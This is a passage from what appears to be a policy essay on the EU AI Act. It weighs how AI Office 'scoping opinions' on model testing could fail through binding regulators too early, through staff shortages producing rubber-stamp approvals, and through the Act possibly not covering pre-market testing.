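The proposal would fail, however, if following the opinion protected a company from later questions, because a document written before training would then restrict the regulator just as it began to learn what the model could do. The EIA Directive avoids this by letting the authority ask for more information after giving its opinion, and an AI version would have to do the same.

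Lack of staff could also defeat it. If 15 providers each released three models a year and asked for two opinions on each, the Office would have to issue 90 opinions a year, about one every four days, with a few dozen people who also have investigations to run. Opinions written at that speed would mostly approve the provider's draft. This would be worse than having no opinions, because the provider could show the approval to customers and to a court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Limiting scoping opinions to those providers would make the workload manageable.

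The remaining threat is that the Act may not cover testing before a model reaches the market. In that case, the Office could not compel a company to submit anything in the first two rows of the table, where an opinion might have prevented the break-ins. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make such an opinion compulsory. Meanwhile, the Office could try a voluntary version with two or three companies, starting with their plans for dangerous tests.
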